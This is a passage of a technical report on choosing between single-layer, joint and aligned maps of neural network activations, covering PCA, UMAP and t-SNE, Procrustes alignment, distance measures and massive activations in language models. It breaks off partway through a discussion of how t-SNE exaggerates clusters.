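# Choosing between global and layer-aligned embeddings of neural network representations

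## Activations, layers and the three kinds of map

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of intermediate states, each a long list of numbers. Researchers often study these states by plotting them as points on a flat map. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows two such maps of the language model Qwen3-4B adding three ten-digit numbers. In one, the points lie along continuous curves that run from digit to digit, and in the other, the curves are broken into separate pieces.

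Both maps show the same model doing the same task and come from the same family of mapping software. The first was fitted to the network's last layer only, while the second was fitted to every layer and keeps each sum in a similar position from one layer to the next.

### Activations and their tables

A network computes in stages called layers, each of which takes the numbers from the previous stage and produces new ones. The list of numbers a layer produces for one input is that input's activation at that layer. A list of 1,000 numbers fixes a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions, just as two numbers fix a point on a page. This original space, before anyone reduces it to a drawing, is the layer's full space. Inputs that produce similar lists lie close together in it, so its clusters and curves may show what the layer distinguishes.

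Running N inputs through L layers produces L tables, one per layer, with a row for each input and a column for each number in the activation. A given row, such as row 17, belongs to the same input in every table. Wen and colleagues used 10,000 sums and 36 layers, which gives 36 tables of 10,000 rows each.

Language models split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute a separate activation for each token at each layer, so the analyst has to decide how to turn them into a single row of that layer's table. Wen and colleagues mostly use the activation from which the model produces the fifth digit of its answer. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026), a study of robot-control models, instead averages over the words of the instruction. It has ten scenes with six possible targets each, so every layer's table has 60 rows, one for each condition. Averaging can erase a difference that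 is present in only one word's activation, and no later choice of map can recover it.

### The residual stream

The tables need not have the same number of columns. *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks* (Rauber, Fadel and colleagues, 2017) studies two image classifiers. One has a layer of 4,096 neurons followed by a layer of 512, and a row of 4,096 numbers can't be placed directly in the same space as a row of 512. The other has four hidden layers (layers between input and output) of 1,000 neurons each. Its tables could be stacked, but the result wouldn't be meaningful, because each layer computes its thousand numbers afresh and the fifth column in one layer has no particular relation to the fifth column in the next.

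Transformers, the design behind most large language models, are better behaved here. Each token starts as a vector of $d$ numbers, and each layer adds something to that vector rather than replacing it. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) writes the standard update as

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + F_l(x_l),$$

where $x_l$ is the activation at layer $l$ and $F_l$ is what the layer computes. Written out, the state after three layers is the starting vector plus three additions. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. Its width $d$ runs from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones, and it stays the same from the first layer to the last. What one layer adds also persists until some later layer removes it. An input's activation at layer 12 is therefore its activation at layer 11 plus a change, and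 the distance between the two at least means something.

The individual columns of the residual stream have no special status, because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, rotating the whole stream along with the weights that connect to it would not change the model's behavior. Such a rotation also preserves the distances between points, which is a decent reason to look at maps of the points instead of at columns.

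*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a design that widens the residual stream into several parallel copies and mixes them at each layer with a learned matrix. The state has the same shape at every layer, so the activation tables can still be stacked. But each layer now adds to a mixture of the old copies instead of to the old state itself, and anyone plotting the state has to pick one copy, average the copies or concatenate them. According to *Ablate and Rescue*, most interpretability methods assume a single stream and do not carry over directly.

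### From thousands of dimensions to two

In this report, a map is a placement of activations in two or three dimensions. Researchers also call it a projection or an embedding, but "embedding" is ambiguous because many papers also use it for the original high-dimensional vectors.

The oldest common method is principal component analysis (PCA). It finds the direction in the full space along which the points have the greatest variance, or spread, and then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance. These two directions become the axes of the map, and PCA projects every point perpendicularly onto the plane they span. This can make distant points overlap, but it never increases the distance between two points. Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, note PCA's main assumption, that variance corresponds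 to meaningful structure. A network could rely heavily on a direction with little variance, and a two-axis PCA map would leave it out. PCA's axes are fixed once fitted, so one can fit them on one set of activations and plot a different set on the same map.

Neighbour methods, chiefly t-SNE and UMAP, first find which points are near each other in the full space. They then start from some arrangement on the page and move the points step by step, with neighbours attracting each other and other pairs repelling, until the layout more or less settles. In t-SNE, the force between two points depends on how wrong their current spacing is and how close they are on the page, so points that start far apart barely affect each other. The finished map has no meaningful axes and, unlike a PCA projection, can show a gap where the full space has none.

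### What goes into each fit

Running 100 inputs through a network with three layers of equal width gives three tables of 100 rows. There are three ways to turn these tables into maps.

| Kind of map | What goes into the fit | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Single-layer map | One table of 100 rows and nothing else | One picture of 100 points; repeating it for the other layers gives unrelated pictures |
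| Joint map | All three tables stacked into one of 300 rows | One picture of 300 points, three for each input |
| Aligned map | Three tables of 100 rows, plus a record of which rows match | Three pictures of 100 points each, with every input kept near its place in the neighbouring layers |

Counting distances makes the difference concrete. One hundred points have 4,950 pairwise distances, and a single-layer map has only these to respect. The stacked table has 44,850, of which 30,000 run between different layers, so about two thirds of the distances in a joint map concern how the layers lie relative to one another. (Neighbour methods use only the shortest distances in practice, so the real proportions depend on how far apart the layers are.)

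The usual aligned map uses the 14,850 distances within the three layers but none between layers. It also has 200 ties, one per input between layers 1 and 2 and one per input between layers 2 and 3. The standard software guide, umap-learn's *How to use AlignedUMAP*, describes this setup, in which the user supplies a list of datasets, a list of relations between their rows, and a setting for how strongly the ties pull. Since the ties connect rows and not columns, the layers may differ in width. Because the fit uses no between-layer distances, an input's movement from one picture to the next does not measure how far its activation moved in the full space.

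PCA, like UMAP, can be fitted to a single layer or to several layers jointly. The *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) explains that its software fits one PCA to a language model's pooled embedding and final layers because, with separate fits, some of the apparent movement between the panels could come from a change of axes. The pooled fit removes that risk, but its axes don't capture as much of either layer's variance as separate fits would.

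The word "global" is ambiguous here because people apply it to two of the three kinds of map. Wen and colleagues caption their single-layer map "Global geometry", meaning the whole final layer as opposed to the magnified corner in the panel beside it. Elsewhere, a "global embedding" is the joint map, which shows every layer in one picture. A reader who confuses these senses will misjudge whether other layers influenced the map's shape. In the general literature on dimensionality reduction, "global" has a third, unrelated meaning. Sivaraman, Wu and Perer (2022) write in *Emblaze* that PCA is better at capturing "global structure", by which they mean long distances rather than close neighbourhoods, whatever data went into the fit.

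### How people came to map hidden layers

Rauber, Fadel and colleagues observe that before 2017 researchers drew hidden layers mostly to illustrate that a model worked. Their own paper used the maps as a source of findings. They took 2,000 test images from each of three standard datasets and mapped the activations with t-SNE. On photographs of house numbers, each digit split into two clusters, one of dark digits on light backgrounds and one of light digits on dark backgrounds. They then converted the images to outlines, which removes that difference, and retrained the networks. Accuracy rose by 3.96 percentage points for the plain network and 0.65 for the convolutional one. Some kinds of preprocessing were already known to help on this dataset, so the gain does not prove that they interpreted the clusters correctly. Unlike most such maps, though, this one suggested a specific change that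 improved accuracy in a test independent of the map.

The same paper contains all three approaches in some form. Most of its maps are single-layer maps. It shows training with a joint t-SNE of 12,000 points from six snapshots of one layer. This works because the layer keeps the same width and neurons throughout. It shows the passage through successive layers with one map per layer, all started from the same layout, which is a weak form of alignment. Separately made t-SNE maps would not work because small changes in the data can rearrange the clusters so much that no rotation or shift will match them up.

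A shared starting layout does not keep points in place afterwards. Rauber, Falcão and Telea (2016), in *Visualizing Time-Dependent Data Using Dynamic t-SNE*, therefore added a penalty for movement between successive maps. They also noticed that clear clusters in later maps could induce better separation in earlier ones. The possibility that one map's shape affects its neighbours was thus published a decade before the addition study, where the suspected influence is in the opposite direction, from early layers to late ones.

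Several variants followed. *Visualizing the PHATE of Neural Networks* (2019) put the hidden units of all layers and all training epochs into one map, with a point for each unit instead of each input. In *2-MAP*, Liu (2020) modified UMAP to fit two maps at once, with a term that aligns them. In *Visualizing Learning Space in Neural Network Hidden Layers*, Cantareira, Paulovich and Etemad (2020) aligned maps of layers with different widths. One limitation they listed is that forcing the maps to align can distort them. *LayerFlow* (2025) applied Aligned UMAP and PCA to the layers of BERT, an early transformer language model.

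Researchers have still not settled on one approach since then. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) fits a separate UMAP to every layer of three models and chooses the number of neighbours separately for each fit, so its maps differ from layer to layer in settings as well as data. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) fits PCA separately at four layers and sensibly computes no clustering statistics from the result. Other papers fit the layers jointly. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) trains a small network to compress residual-stream vectors from every sublayer to two dimensions, and *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) computes one PCA basis from all layers stacked together.

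### Intrinsic geometry and path dependence

The recent vocabulary for the conflict between maps comes from Appendix K.2 of *The Shape of Addition*, where Wen and colleagues write that their final-layer map "depicts the intrinsic geometry" while the aligned one "captures the path-dependent evolution". They attribute the breaks in the aligned map to the alignment.

The distinction is useful, but "intrinsic geometry" is too strong a label for a single-layer UMAP. A layer's intrinsic geometry is the distances and connections among its points in the full space, which don't depend on the drawing or on any other layer. A single-layer UMAP approximates this geometry and may add or hide a gap. A path-dependent picture is a map of one layer whose shape also depends on the layers mapped with it. Aligned maps are path-dependent by design. Joint maps are also path-dependent, though less obviously, because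 adding a fourth layer to the stack of 300 rows may shift the points of the first three on the page even though nothing in those layers has changed.

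## Deciding what the map should show

People who plot activations usually want to know which inputs a layer separates, at which layer a distinction first appears, or how far an input's activation moves between layers. These questions depend on different distances, so a map that suits one can mislead about another.

### Matching the map to the question

Which inputs a layer separates depends only on the distances within that layer. A single-layer map suits this question best, since no other layer can affect its shape. A visible gap on the map still needs checking, and the lack of a gap is even weaker evidence. In *Fresh in memory* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a language model on two datasets in turn, then trained a probe (a small model that predicts a chosen quantity from activations) to recognise which dataset an item came from. The probe found a direction that separated the two groups,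 but the groups overlapped completely on a PCA map of the same activations. The map's two axes captured less than 13% of the variance, and the difference between the groups lay in directions the map left out.

To find where a distinction first appears, the analyst has to compare how separated the inputs are in successive layers. A row of single-layer maps with identical settings allows this comparison, although it's hard to find the same input from panel to panel. An aligned map makes inputs easy to follow, but the alignment lets later layers affect the layout of earlier ones as well as the reverse, so a split at layer 20 may show faintly in the map of layer 18. It is safer to use the aligned map to see which inputs split off, and to identify the layer where they split by measuring separation in each layer's full space.

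The layer at which content becomes readable also depends on the decoder. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, trained small 12-layer language models and decoded every layer with the model's own output weights. On average, the final prediction became the top choice and stayed there at layer 9.2, though at 39% of positions this happened only at the last layer. A decoder trained separately for each layer can read content much earlier.

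To show how far an activation moves between layers, a map must include distances between layers. Of the three kinds of map, only the joint map does, and only where the layers share coordinates, as in the residual stream. One can also compute the exact distance without a map, by subtracting one activation from the other and taking the length of the difference, but one still has to decide what should count as movement.

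### A square that turns and shifts

Suppose a network has two layers with two units each, and four inputs A, B, C and D sit at the corners of a unit square in layer 1. Layer 2 rotates the square 90 degrees about its centre and shifts it 10 units to the right.

| Input | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Distance moved | After centring each layer | After centring and Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | (11, 0) | 11.00 | 1 | 0 |
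| B | (1, 0) | (11, 1) | 10.05 | 1 | 0 |
| C | (1, 1) | (10, 1) | 9.00 | 1 | 0 |
| D | (0, 1) | (10, 0) | 10.05 | 1 | 0 |

The distances within each layer are the same, 1 along every side of the square and about 1.41 along each diagonal. Two single-layer PCA maps would therefore show the same square twice. Its orientation on the page would be arbitrary, because PCA chooses its axes by variance and a square has equal variance in every direction.

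A joint PCA gives a very different impression. The squared distances of the eight points from their common mean add up to 204, of which the shift contributes 200 and the two squares 4. The first axis runs along the shift and accounts for 202 of the 204, or 99%. The extra 2 comes from the squares' width along that axis. Drawn to scale, the map accurately shows two small squares far apart, but it's hard to see from it that the squares are the same.

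Procrustes alignment removes the shift and the turn. It first centres each layer by subtracting the layer's mean from every row, which gives tables $X$ and $Y$. It then finds the rotation or reflection $R$ that minimises $\|XR - Y\|$, the overall mismatch between matching rows. As Oskin sets out, the solution comes from the singular value decomposition, which factors a matrix into two rotations and a stretch. If $X^\top Y = U\Sigma V^\top$, then $R = UV^\top$. Here $R$ is the quarter turn, and the remaining mismatch is zero.

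A therefore moved 11 units in the full space and 1 unit relative to the other inputs, and it contributed 0 to any change of shape. A claim that "the representation changes a lot at layer 2" could be based on any of these three numbers.

### What "intrinsic" can mean

Wen and colleagues say their final-layer map shows intrinsic geometry. That term can refer to at least three kinds of distance, and points that are close by one measure may not be close by another.

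The simplest measures are the straight-line distance between two activations and the angle between them. Rotating the whole layer changes neither. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026) treats positions, lengths and axis directions as incidental results of training, and angular relationships as part of the intrinsic structure that separately trained models share.

Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, objects that even these distances depend on arbitrary coordinates. Stretching a layer's activations along some direction and undoing the stretch before the next step would change the distances between those activations without changing the network's behavior. Across ten language models, the ordering of distances between output distributions had a mean rank correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.62 for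 distances between middle-layer activations.

The objection is weaker for ordinary transformers, whose layers usually rescale each activation before applying their weights. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) points out that this normalisation fixes the model's angles. Without it, the weights could compensate for any invertible stretch of the activations. Normalisation generally prevents this, though the weights can still compensate for a rotation. Angles in a trained transformer are therefore less arbitrary than the general argument implies, but this doesn't make them a measure of what the model uses.

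**Distance along the surface.** Activations often lie on a curve or curved sheet, and the straight line between two of them may leave it. The ends of a half-circle of radius 1 are 2 apart in a straight line and about 3.14 apart along the curve. To estimate the distance along the curve or sheet, the analyst links each point to its $k$ nearest neighbours and adds up the lengths of the links on the shortest chain between the two points.

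In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) did this with $k = 10$ for GPT-2's representations of the years 1900 to 1999. Ordering the points by distance from 1900 along the chain recovered the calendar order with a rank correlation above 0.99. They also proved that if the cosine similarity of nearby points depends only on how far apart the underlying values are, distances along the curve are proportional to distances between those values.

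Some evidence suggests that this distance tracks behaviour better. In *PersonaManifold* (2026), a study of how language models represent personas, it predicted which personas behave alike 5 to 6 percentage points better than straight-line distance. The gain was 11 to 12 points for pairs where the two distances differed most, and just over 1 point where the surface was nearly flat. This fits the finding in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) that a straight line approximates the path along a surface well only for nearby points.

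The estimate depends on $k$, however. *A Navigable Manifold of Hypothesized Consciousness-Spectrum States in Language Model Representations* (2026) reports that chain distances in four text-embedding models were on average about 2.4 times as long as straight-line distances at $k = 10$ and 1.8 times as long at $k = 30$. A ratio above 1 does not prove curvature, since a chain through scattered points zigzags even when the surface is flat. A single-layer UMAP also starts from nearest neighbours, so this is probably the kind of intrinsic geometry it comes closest to showing.

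**Distance by effect on the output.** Two activations could also count as close when the network does nearly the same thing with both. For a small change $\delta h$ to an activation $h$, Picozzi measures this with the pullback Fisher metric,

$$G = J^\top H J, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p_h \,\|\, p_{h+\delta h}) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta h^\top G\,\delta h.$$

Here $p_h$ is the model's distribution over next tokens, and the KL divergence measures how much that distribution changes. The matrix $J$, the Jacobian, records how much each coordinate of the final layer's state responds to a small change in each coordinate of $h$. The matrix $H$ converts a change in the final state into a change in the prediction. *FishBack* (2026) defines it as

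$$H = \mathbb{E}_p[w w^\top] - \bar{w}\bar{w}^\top,$$

the covariance of the output weight vectors $w$ (one for each token in the vocabulary) under the predicted probabilities, where $\bar{w}$ is their mean. Setting $H$ to the identity matrix gives the simpler version that *Prompt Geometry* (2026) mentions, which measures plain straight-line movement in the output.

For example, let $G$ have 4 and 0.04 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A step of 0.1 along the first coordinate changes the prediction by $\tfrac12 \times 4 \times 0.01 = 0.02$, and an equal step along the second changes it by 0.0002. A map based on straight-line distance shows the two steps as equally long. The approximation is accurate for small steps. Across 99 measurements in 11 models, Picozzi found that the ratio of actual to predicted change had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

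For points farther apart, one has to add up small steps along a path, as Yu, Inal and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations*, do with

$$L = \int \sqrt{v^\top G\, v}\; dt,$$

where $v$ is the velocity along the path. Finding the shortest path is expensive, so they follow the straight line and measure its length with $G$. In a check on small image autoencoders, a closely related straight-line measure ranked pairs almost exactly as the full calculation did.

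This distance is intrinsic to a layer only in a loose sense, because $J$ depends on all the later layers. It also accounts only for the next token, so a difference that the model will use three words later can have almost no length under $G$.

### Centring, scaling and angles

Even with plain distances, the analyst has to decide how to prepare the tables. Centring leaves straight-line distances within a layer unchanged but can completely change the angles. In layer 2 of the square example, A and D lie in the same direction from the origin, so their cosine distance (1 minus the cosine of the angle between them) is 0, and all four corners fit within an angle of 6 degrees. In layer 1, A is at the origin, so it has no direction. After centring, neighbouring corners are 90 degrees apart and opposite corners 180 degrees apart in both layers. A cosine-based map of the raw tables would therefore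 show a change of shape caused entirely by the shift between layers.

Scaling each activation to unit length discards its size and keeps its direction. For two unit vectors the squared straight-line distance equals twice the cosine distance, so a neighbour method finds the same neighbours with either. Scaling has a good justification in transformers that use the common normalisation RMSNorm, which replaces $h$ with

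$$n(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\|h\|}$$

before a layer reads it. Such a layer can't see the length of $h$. Length still affects how much a later addition can turn the vector, though, and scaling hides its growth, which was 1.74-fold between layers 8 and 11 in Oskin's models.

The order of the two steps also matters. RMSNorm acts on the raw activation without subtracting an average over the analyst's inputs, so angles measured without centring are closer to what the model uses. Angles measured after centring better show how the inputs differ from one another. An easy safeguard is to repeat the analysis with another distance. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* measures the distance between two emotions by how well a classifier separates them, then repeats the analysis with the cosine distance between their mean activations, and its main findings still hold.

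### A few very large coordinates

In many language models, a few coordinates take very large values on some tokens. Researchers call these values massive activations. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports maximum values around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model.

A huge value that every activation shares mostly distorts the angles between them. For example, if two activations both have 8,000 in one coordinate, and their remaining coordinates form vectors of length 100 at right angles to each other, their cosine similarity is 0.9998 with the large coordinate and 0 without it. Their straight-line distance is about 141 either way. Centring the activations would remove the problem. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) reports that in two Gemma-3 models, a single coordinate substantially inflated the similarity between the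 directions for negation in different languages. The researchers set that coordinate to zero before comparing the directions.

When only some activations have the huge value, centring doesn't help, and PCA's first axis separates those activations from the rest. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the first principal component held 70 to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models. In GPT-2, leaving out the first token of each text reduced the share from 97% to 4%. In Qwen-2.5-7B the same step left it at 99.7%, so the large values there aren't confined to the first token. At an early layer of Qwen3-8B, removing the 0.8% of activations with extreme lengths cut the share from 99.7% to 2.9%, so an unfiltered PCA map of that layer mostly shows how those few activations differ from the rest.

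The effect also varies with depth. In Pythia-160M, a small 12-layer model, Delisle and Tan measured a first-component share of 5% at the input embedding, 93% at layer 3, 45% at layer 10 and 6% after the final normalisation. Untrained copies of the model stayed between 4 and 5% almost throughout. A row of PCA maps comparing the trained model's layers would seem to show the whole representation collapsing onto a line and then spreading out again, even if most tokens did neither.

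*Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) reports less extreme figures, with the largest single coordinate holding about 9% of the variance on average and 17% at most. The results don't necessarily conflict, since a principal component can combine several coordinates, and the models and texts differ. Tables with one late token per input, like those of the addition study, exclude the first token. It is sensible to check the lengths of the activations and the first component's share of the variance before drawing a map.

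Leaving out a dominant direction may improve the map, but the model may still need that direction. When Delisle and Tan removed it from the output of one early block in Llama-3.1-8B, the model's prediction loss rose from 2.6 to 10.9, while removing a random direction had no measurable effect. The dominant direction does not seem to hold much of the content that analysts look for, however. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) compared transformers with Mamba models, whose variance is spread far more evenly. Removing the leading components reduced a probe's accuracy on factual relations by similar amounts in both. The nearest neighbours of individual tokens also agreed closely between the two, so neighbour methods are probably less affected by a dominant direction than PCA is.

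### Whether the rotation matters

Procrustes alignment ignores the quarter turn in the square example, which is right when the question is what a layer contains. A probe trained on layer 1 can separate A and B from C and D using the vertical coordinate. A new probe trained on layer 2 can do the same using the horizontal coordinate, where A and B are at 11 and C and D are at 10. Harvey and Lipshutz (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, prove more generally that the Procrustes distance between two representations limits how much their best linear readouts can differ. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) applies the same idea by rotating every layer onto a target layer before looking for changes in the logical state.

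The network's own weights are not fresh probes. A later weight that reads the vertical coordinate groups A with B in layer 1, but A with D in layer 2. If the output depended only on that weight, the distance between A and B by effect would go from zero to something positive, while their straight-line distance stayed at 1. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) gives the algebra. If $Q$ rotates the activation $h$ and $W$ is the weight matrix that reads it, then

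$$(hQ)(Q^\top W) = hW,$$

so the rotation cancels when the reading weights turn with it. Elhage and colleagues had this kind of joint rotation in mind when they noted that the residual stream has no special axes. A turn between two layers of a finished network is different, because the weights that read the result stay where they are.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) tested a fixed reader by using feature directions learned from one small Pythia model to reconstruct the activations of other models that differed only in their random seed. The reconstructions were worse than predicting the average, but a Procrustes rotation restored most of the accuracy. Directions also shift within a model. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) compares each concept's direction at the start and end of the layers where it forms, and reports a mean cosine of 0.285 across 493 concept-model pairs, an angle of about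 73 degrees. Some of that change may come from new content rather than rotation.

Oskin has evidence for both sides. In his models, the arrangement of concepts turns by about 29 degrees per layer. The particular orientation seems not to matter, since 25 training runs with 13 different fixed rotations built in reached the same quality. But those networks could adapt their weights to the rotation during training. When he turned the vectors that attention passes between tokens in finished models by 10 degrees towards the output directions, the loss rose 64 times as much as under a random turn of the same size. The prediction arrived mostly by addition, not rotation. These are small models, and the ratio fell to 16 for a 40-degree turn, but a rotation that a newly trained probe could undo clearly did harm.

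The clearest example of a useful rotation is in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026), which studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to break a line in text of fixed width. The model represents the number of characters so far in the line on one curve and the line width on another. In the residual stream, matching points on the two curves have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Certain attention heads rotate one curve onto the other, which raises the similarity to nearly 1. The alignment is slightly offset, so each count lines up with a width slightly larger than itself. The match is therefore strongest just before the line is full, which is how the model detects that the line is about to end.

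A Procrustes fit that paired each count with the equal width would remove that offset, and with it the part of the geometry that the model uses. It is unclear how common such twisting is. Bassi and Tomar, in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for it in four other tasks and found that it depends on the architecture. In a comparison that included two Gemma-2 models, twisting was 4 to 10 times stronger in Qwen3-4B. The addition study also used Qwen3-4B, so anyone comparing that model's layers should report the differences both before and after removing the rotation.

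## Mapping one layer by itself

A single-layer map uses only one table of activations, so rotation between layers is not an issue. The addition study drew its single-layer map with UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection), which McInnes, Healy and Melville introduced in *UMAP* (2018). UMAP builds a graph that links each activation to its nearest neighbours, then lays that graph out on the page. Most of its distortions follow from the details of these two stages.

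### The graph of neighbours

For each activation $x_i$, UMAP searches for the $k$ nearest others. Let $\rho_i$ be the distance to the closest of them. The link from $x_i$ to a neighbour $x_j$ gets the weight

$$w_{i\to j} = \exp\left(-\frac{\max(0,\; d(x_i,x_j)-\rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right),$$

and every point outside the $k$ neighbours gets zero. UMAP chooses the scale $\sigma_i$ separately for each activation, so that its weights add up to $\log_2 k$.

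Suppose $k = 4$ and the neighbours lie at distances 1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2. The weights must add up to 2, which requires a $\sigma_i$ of about 0.41 and gives weights of 1, 0.615, 0.297 and 0.088. Doubling all four distances doubles $\sigma_i$ and leaves the weights unchanged. Adding 10 to all four also leaves them unchanged, because $\rho_i$ grows by 10 as well. So UMAP gives the nearest neighbour a weight of 1 however distant it is, and assigns the same four weights whether the fourth neighbour is twice as far away as the nearest or only 9% farther.

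The weight from $x_i$ to $x_j$ usually differs from the weight in the other direction, and UMAP merges the two with

$$w_{ij} = w_{i\to j} + w_{j\to i} - w_{i\to j}\,w_{j\to i}.$$

Weights of 0.6 and 0.3 combine to give 0.72. If $x_j$ is a neighbour of $x_i$ but not the reverse, the one weight stays the same, so two points are linked if either point is a neighbour of the other.

### The layout

UMAP normally starts from a spectral layout, which takes its coordinates from eigenvectors of a matrix that describes the graph and tends to put strongly linked points close together. It then measures the similarity of two points on the page by

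$$v_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + a\,r_{ij}^{2b}},$$

where $r_{ij}$ is their distance on the page, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that control how quickly similarity falls with distance. The published aim is to minimise the cross-entropy between the two sets of similarities,

$$-\sum_{i<j}\Big[w_{ij}\log v_{ij} + (1-w_{ij})\log(1-v_{ij})\Big].$$

Each pair's contribution is smallest when $v_{ij} = w_{ij}$. The first term falls as the two points approach each other, so it acts as an attraction, and the second acts as a repulsion. Differentiating with respect to $r$ gives their strengths:

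$$\text{attraction} = w\,\frac{2ab\,r^{2b-1}}{1+a r^{2b}}, \qquad \text{repulsion} = (1-w)\,\frac{2b}{r\,(1+a r^{2b})}.$$

With $a = b = 1$ and the factors $w$ and $1-w$ left out, both forces equal 1 at a distance of 1. At 0.1, the repulsion is about 20 and the attraction about 0.2. At 10, the attraction is again about 0.2, but the repulsion is only about 0.002. Two clusters with no links between them therefore push each other a moderate distance apart and then nearly stop, so the width of the gap is a poor measure of how far apart they are in the full space.

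Computing the repulsion for every pair would be slow, so the software samples it. Each time it pulls two linked points together, it pushes one of them away from a few randomly chosen points, five by default. Damrich and Hamprecht (2021), in *On UMAP's true loss function*, worked out what this does on average. The weight on a pair's repulsion falls from $1 - w_{ij}$, which is 1 for almost all pairs, to

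$$\frac{(s_i+s_j)\,m}{2n},$$

where $n$ is the number of points, $m$ is the number of random pushes and $s_i$ is the sum of the weights on $x_i$'s links, typically close to $\log_2 k$. With 10,000 activations and the default 15 neighbours, this comes to about 0.002.

The weaker repulsion changes the similarity that the layout aims for. For a linked pair, the target is now

$$v^*_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij}}{w_{ij} + (s_i+s_j)m/2n},$$

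so a weak link with $w = 0.1$ has a target of 0.98 and a strong one with $w = 0.9$ has a target of 0.998. UMAP computes graded weights and then treats nearly all links alike. To test this, Damrich and Hamprecht reversed the weights in a dataset of worm cells, so that each cell's most distant neighbour had the strongest link. The map looked much the same, if anything more compact. Böhm, Berens and Kobak, in *Attraction-Repulsion Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings* (2020), had similarly found that replacing the weights with plain yes-or-no links changed UMAP's results little.

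Minimising UMAP's published loss properly would remove the discrepancy but produce far too much repulsion, according to *From t-SNE to UMAP with contrastive learning* (2022). UMAP's maps seem to depend more on an accidental balance between attraction and repulsion than on the theory behind the weights. A single-layer UMAP therefore mostly shows which points are neighbours.

### What the settings change

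| Setting | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `n_neighbors` | 15 | The number $k$ of neighbours per activation, and so the scale of structure that the graph can capture |
| `min_dist` | 0.1 | How tightly points may pack on the page, through $a$ and $b$ |
| `metric` | Euclidean | Which activations count as neighbours |
| `random_state` | None | Whether a run can be repeated exactly |

The number of neighbours, $k$, matters most. The API guide for UMAP recommends 2 to 100. Small values preserve fine detail but tend to break the graph into pieces. Large values average the detail away, and once $k$ exceeds the size of a cluster, its members must have links to points outside it. McInnes and colleagues illustrate the danger of small values with points scattered at random through a solid cube, which have no real structure. With few neighbours, UMAP turns the random unevenness of the sample into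 visible structure, which they compare to seeing constellations among the stars. More data reduces the problem, and they advise particular care below 500 points. The robot study's layers have only 60 rows each.

The UMAP paper calls `min_dist` "an essentially aesthetic parameter". It changes how dense a cluster looks without changing the graph. The choice of distance does change the graph, so the earlier cautions about centring and very large coordinates apply even before UMAP lays out the points.

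The random seed affects the approximate search for neighbours and the sampling of pulls and pushes. McInnes and colleagues write that the result is "necessarily different from run to run". Fixing the seed is good practice because it makes a map repeatable, but it only selects one of many possible layouts. The map also depends on the software version. McInnes's *Source code for umap.umap_* contains a warning that a future release will change the default starting layout and optimiser, producing different maps from the same data.

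### Sizes, gaps and thin curves

Because each activation has its own $\sigma_i$, a tight cluster and a loose one with the same number of points can cover similar areas on the page. A cluster's area therefore reflects how many points it has more than how widely they spread in the full space.

UMAP can also make a band look like a line. Damrich and Hamprecht ran it on 1,000 points scattered over a flat, two-dimensional ring and started the layout from the ring itself, which was already a perfect answer. UMAP still contracted the ring's width almost to nothing, because the sampled repulsion is too weak to hold linked points apart. By the published loss, where lower is better, the original ring scores about 136,000, the contracted ring about 70,000, and a layout with all the points infinitely far apart 63,000. The same contraction happened in the worm data, where one cell type varied in two directions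 on a PCA map but formed a thin line in UMAP. The crisp curves in the addition study's single-layer map could also be wider bands in the full space.

The map can also contain false connections. Every activation has at least one link of weight 1, so even a point unlike all the others gets attached to something. The API guide warns that when the distance measure has a maximum value, many such points can artificially connect the whole map. The software has a setting that removes links beyond a chosen distance.

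### Weak clusters that look strong

The theory of how maps exaggerate clusters is more advanced for t-SNE than for UMAP. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, showed that t-SNE recovers clusters that are well separated in the full space. A reader of a map needs the converse, that clusters in the map imply well-separated clusters in the data. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, proved that the converse is false.

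Their argument rests on a simple property of the weights. For each point, t-SNE computes

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{l\neq i}\exp(-\|x_i-x_l\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}.$$

Adding a constant $C$ to every squared distance multiplies the numerator of each weight and every term of its denominator by $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$. This factor cancels, so the weights and the layouts that t-SNE can converge to stay the same.

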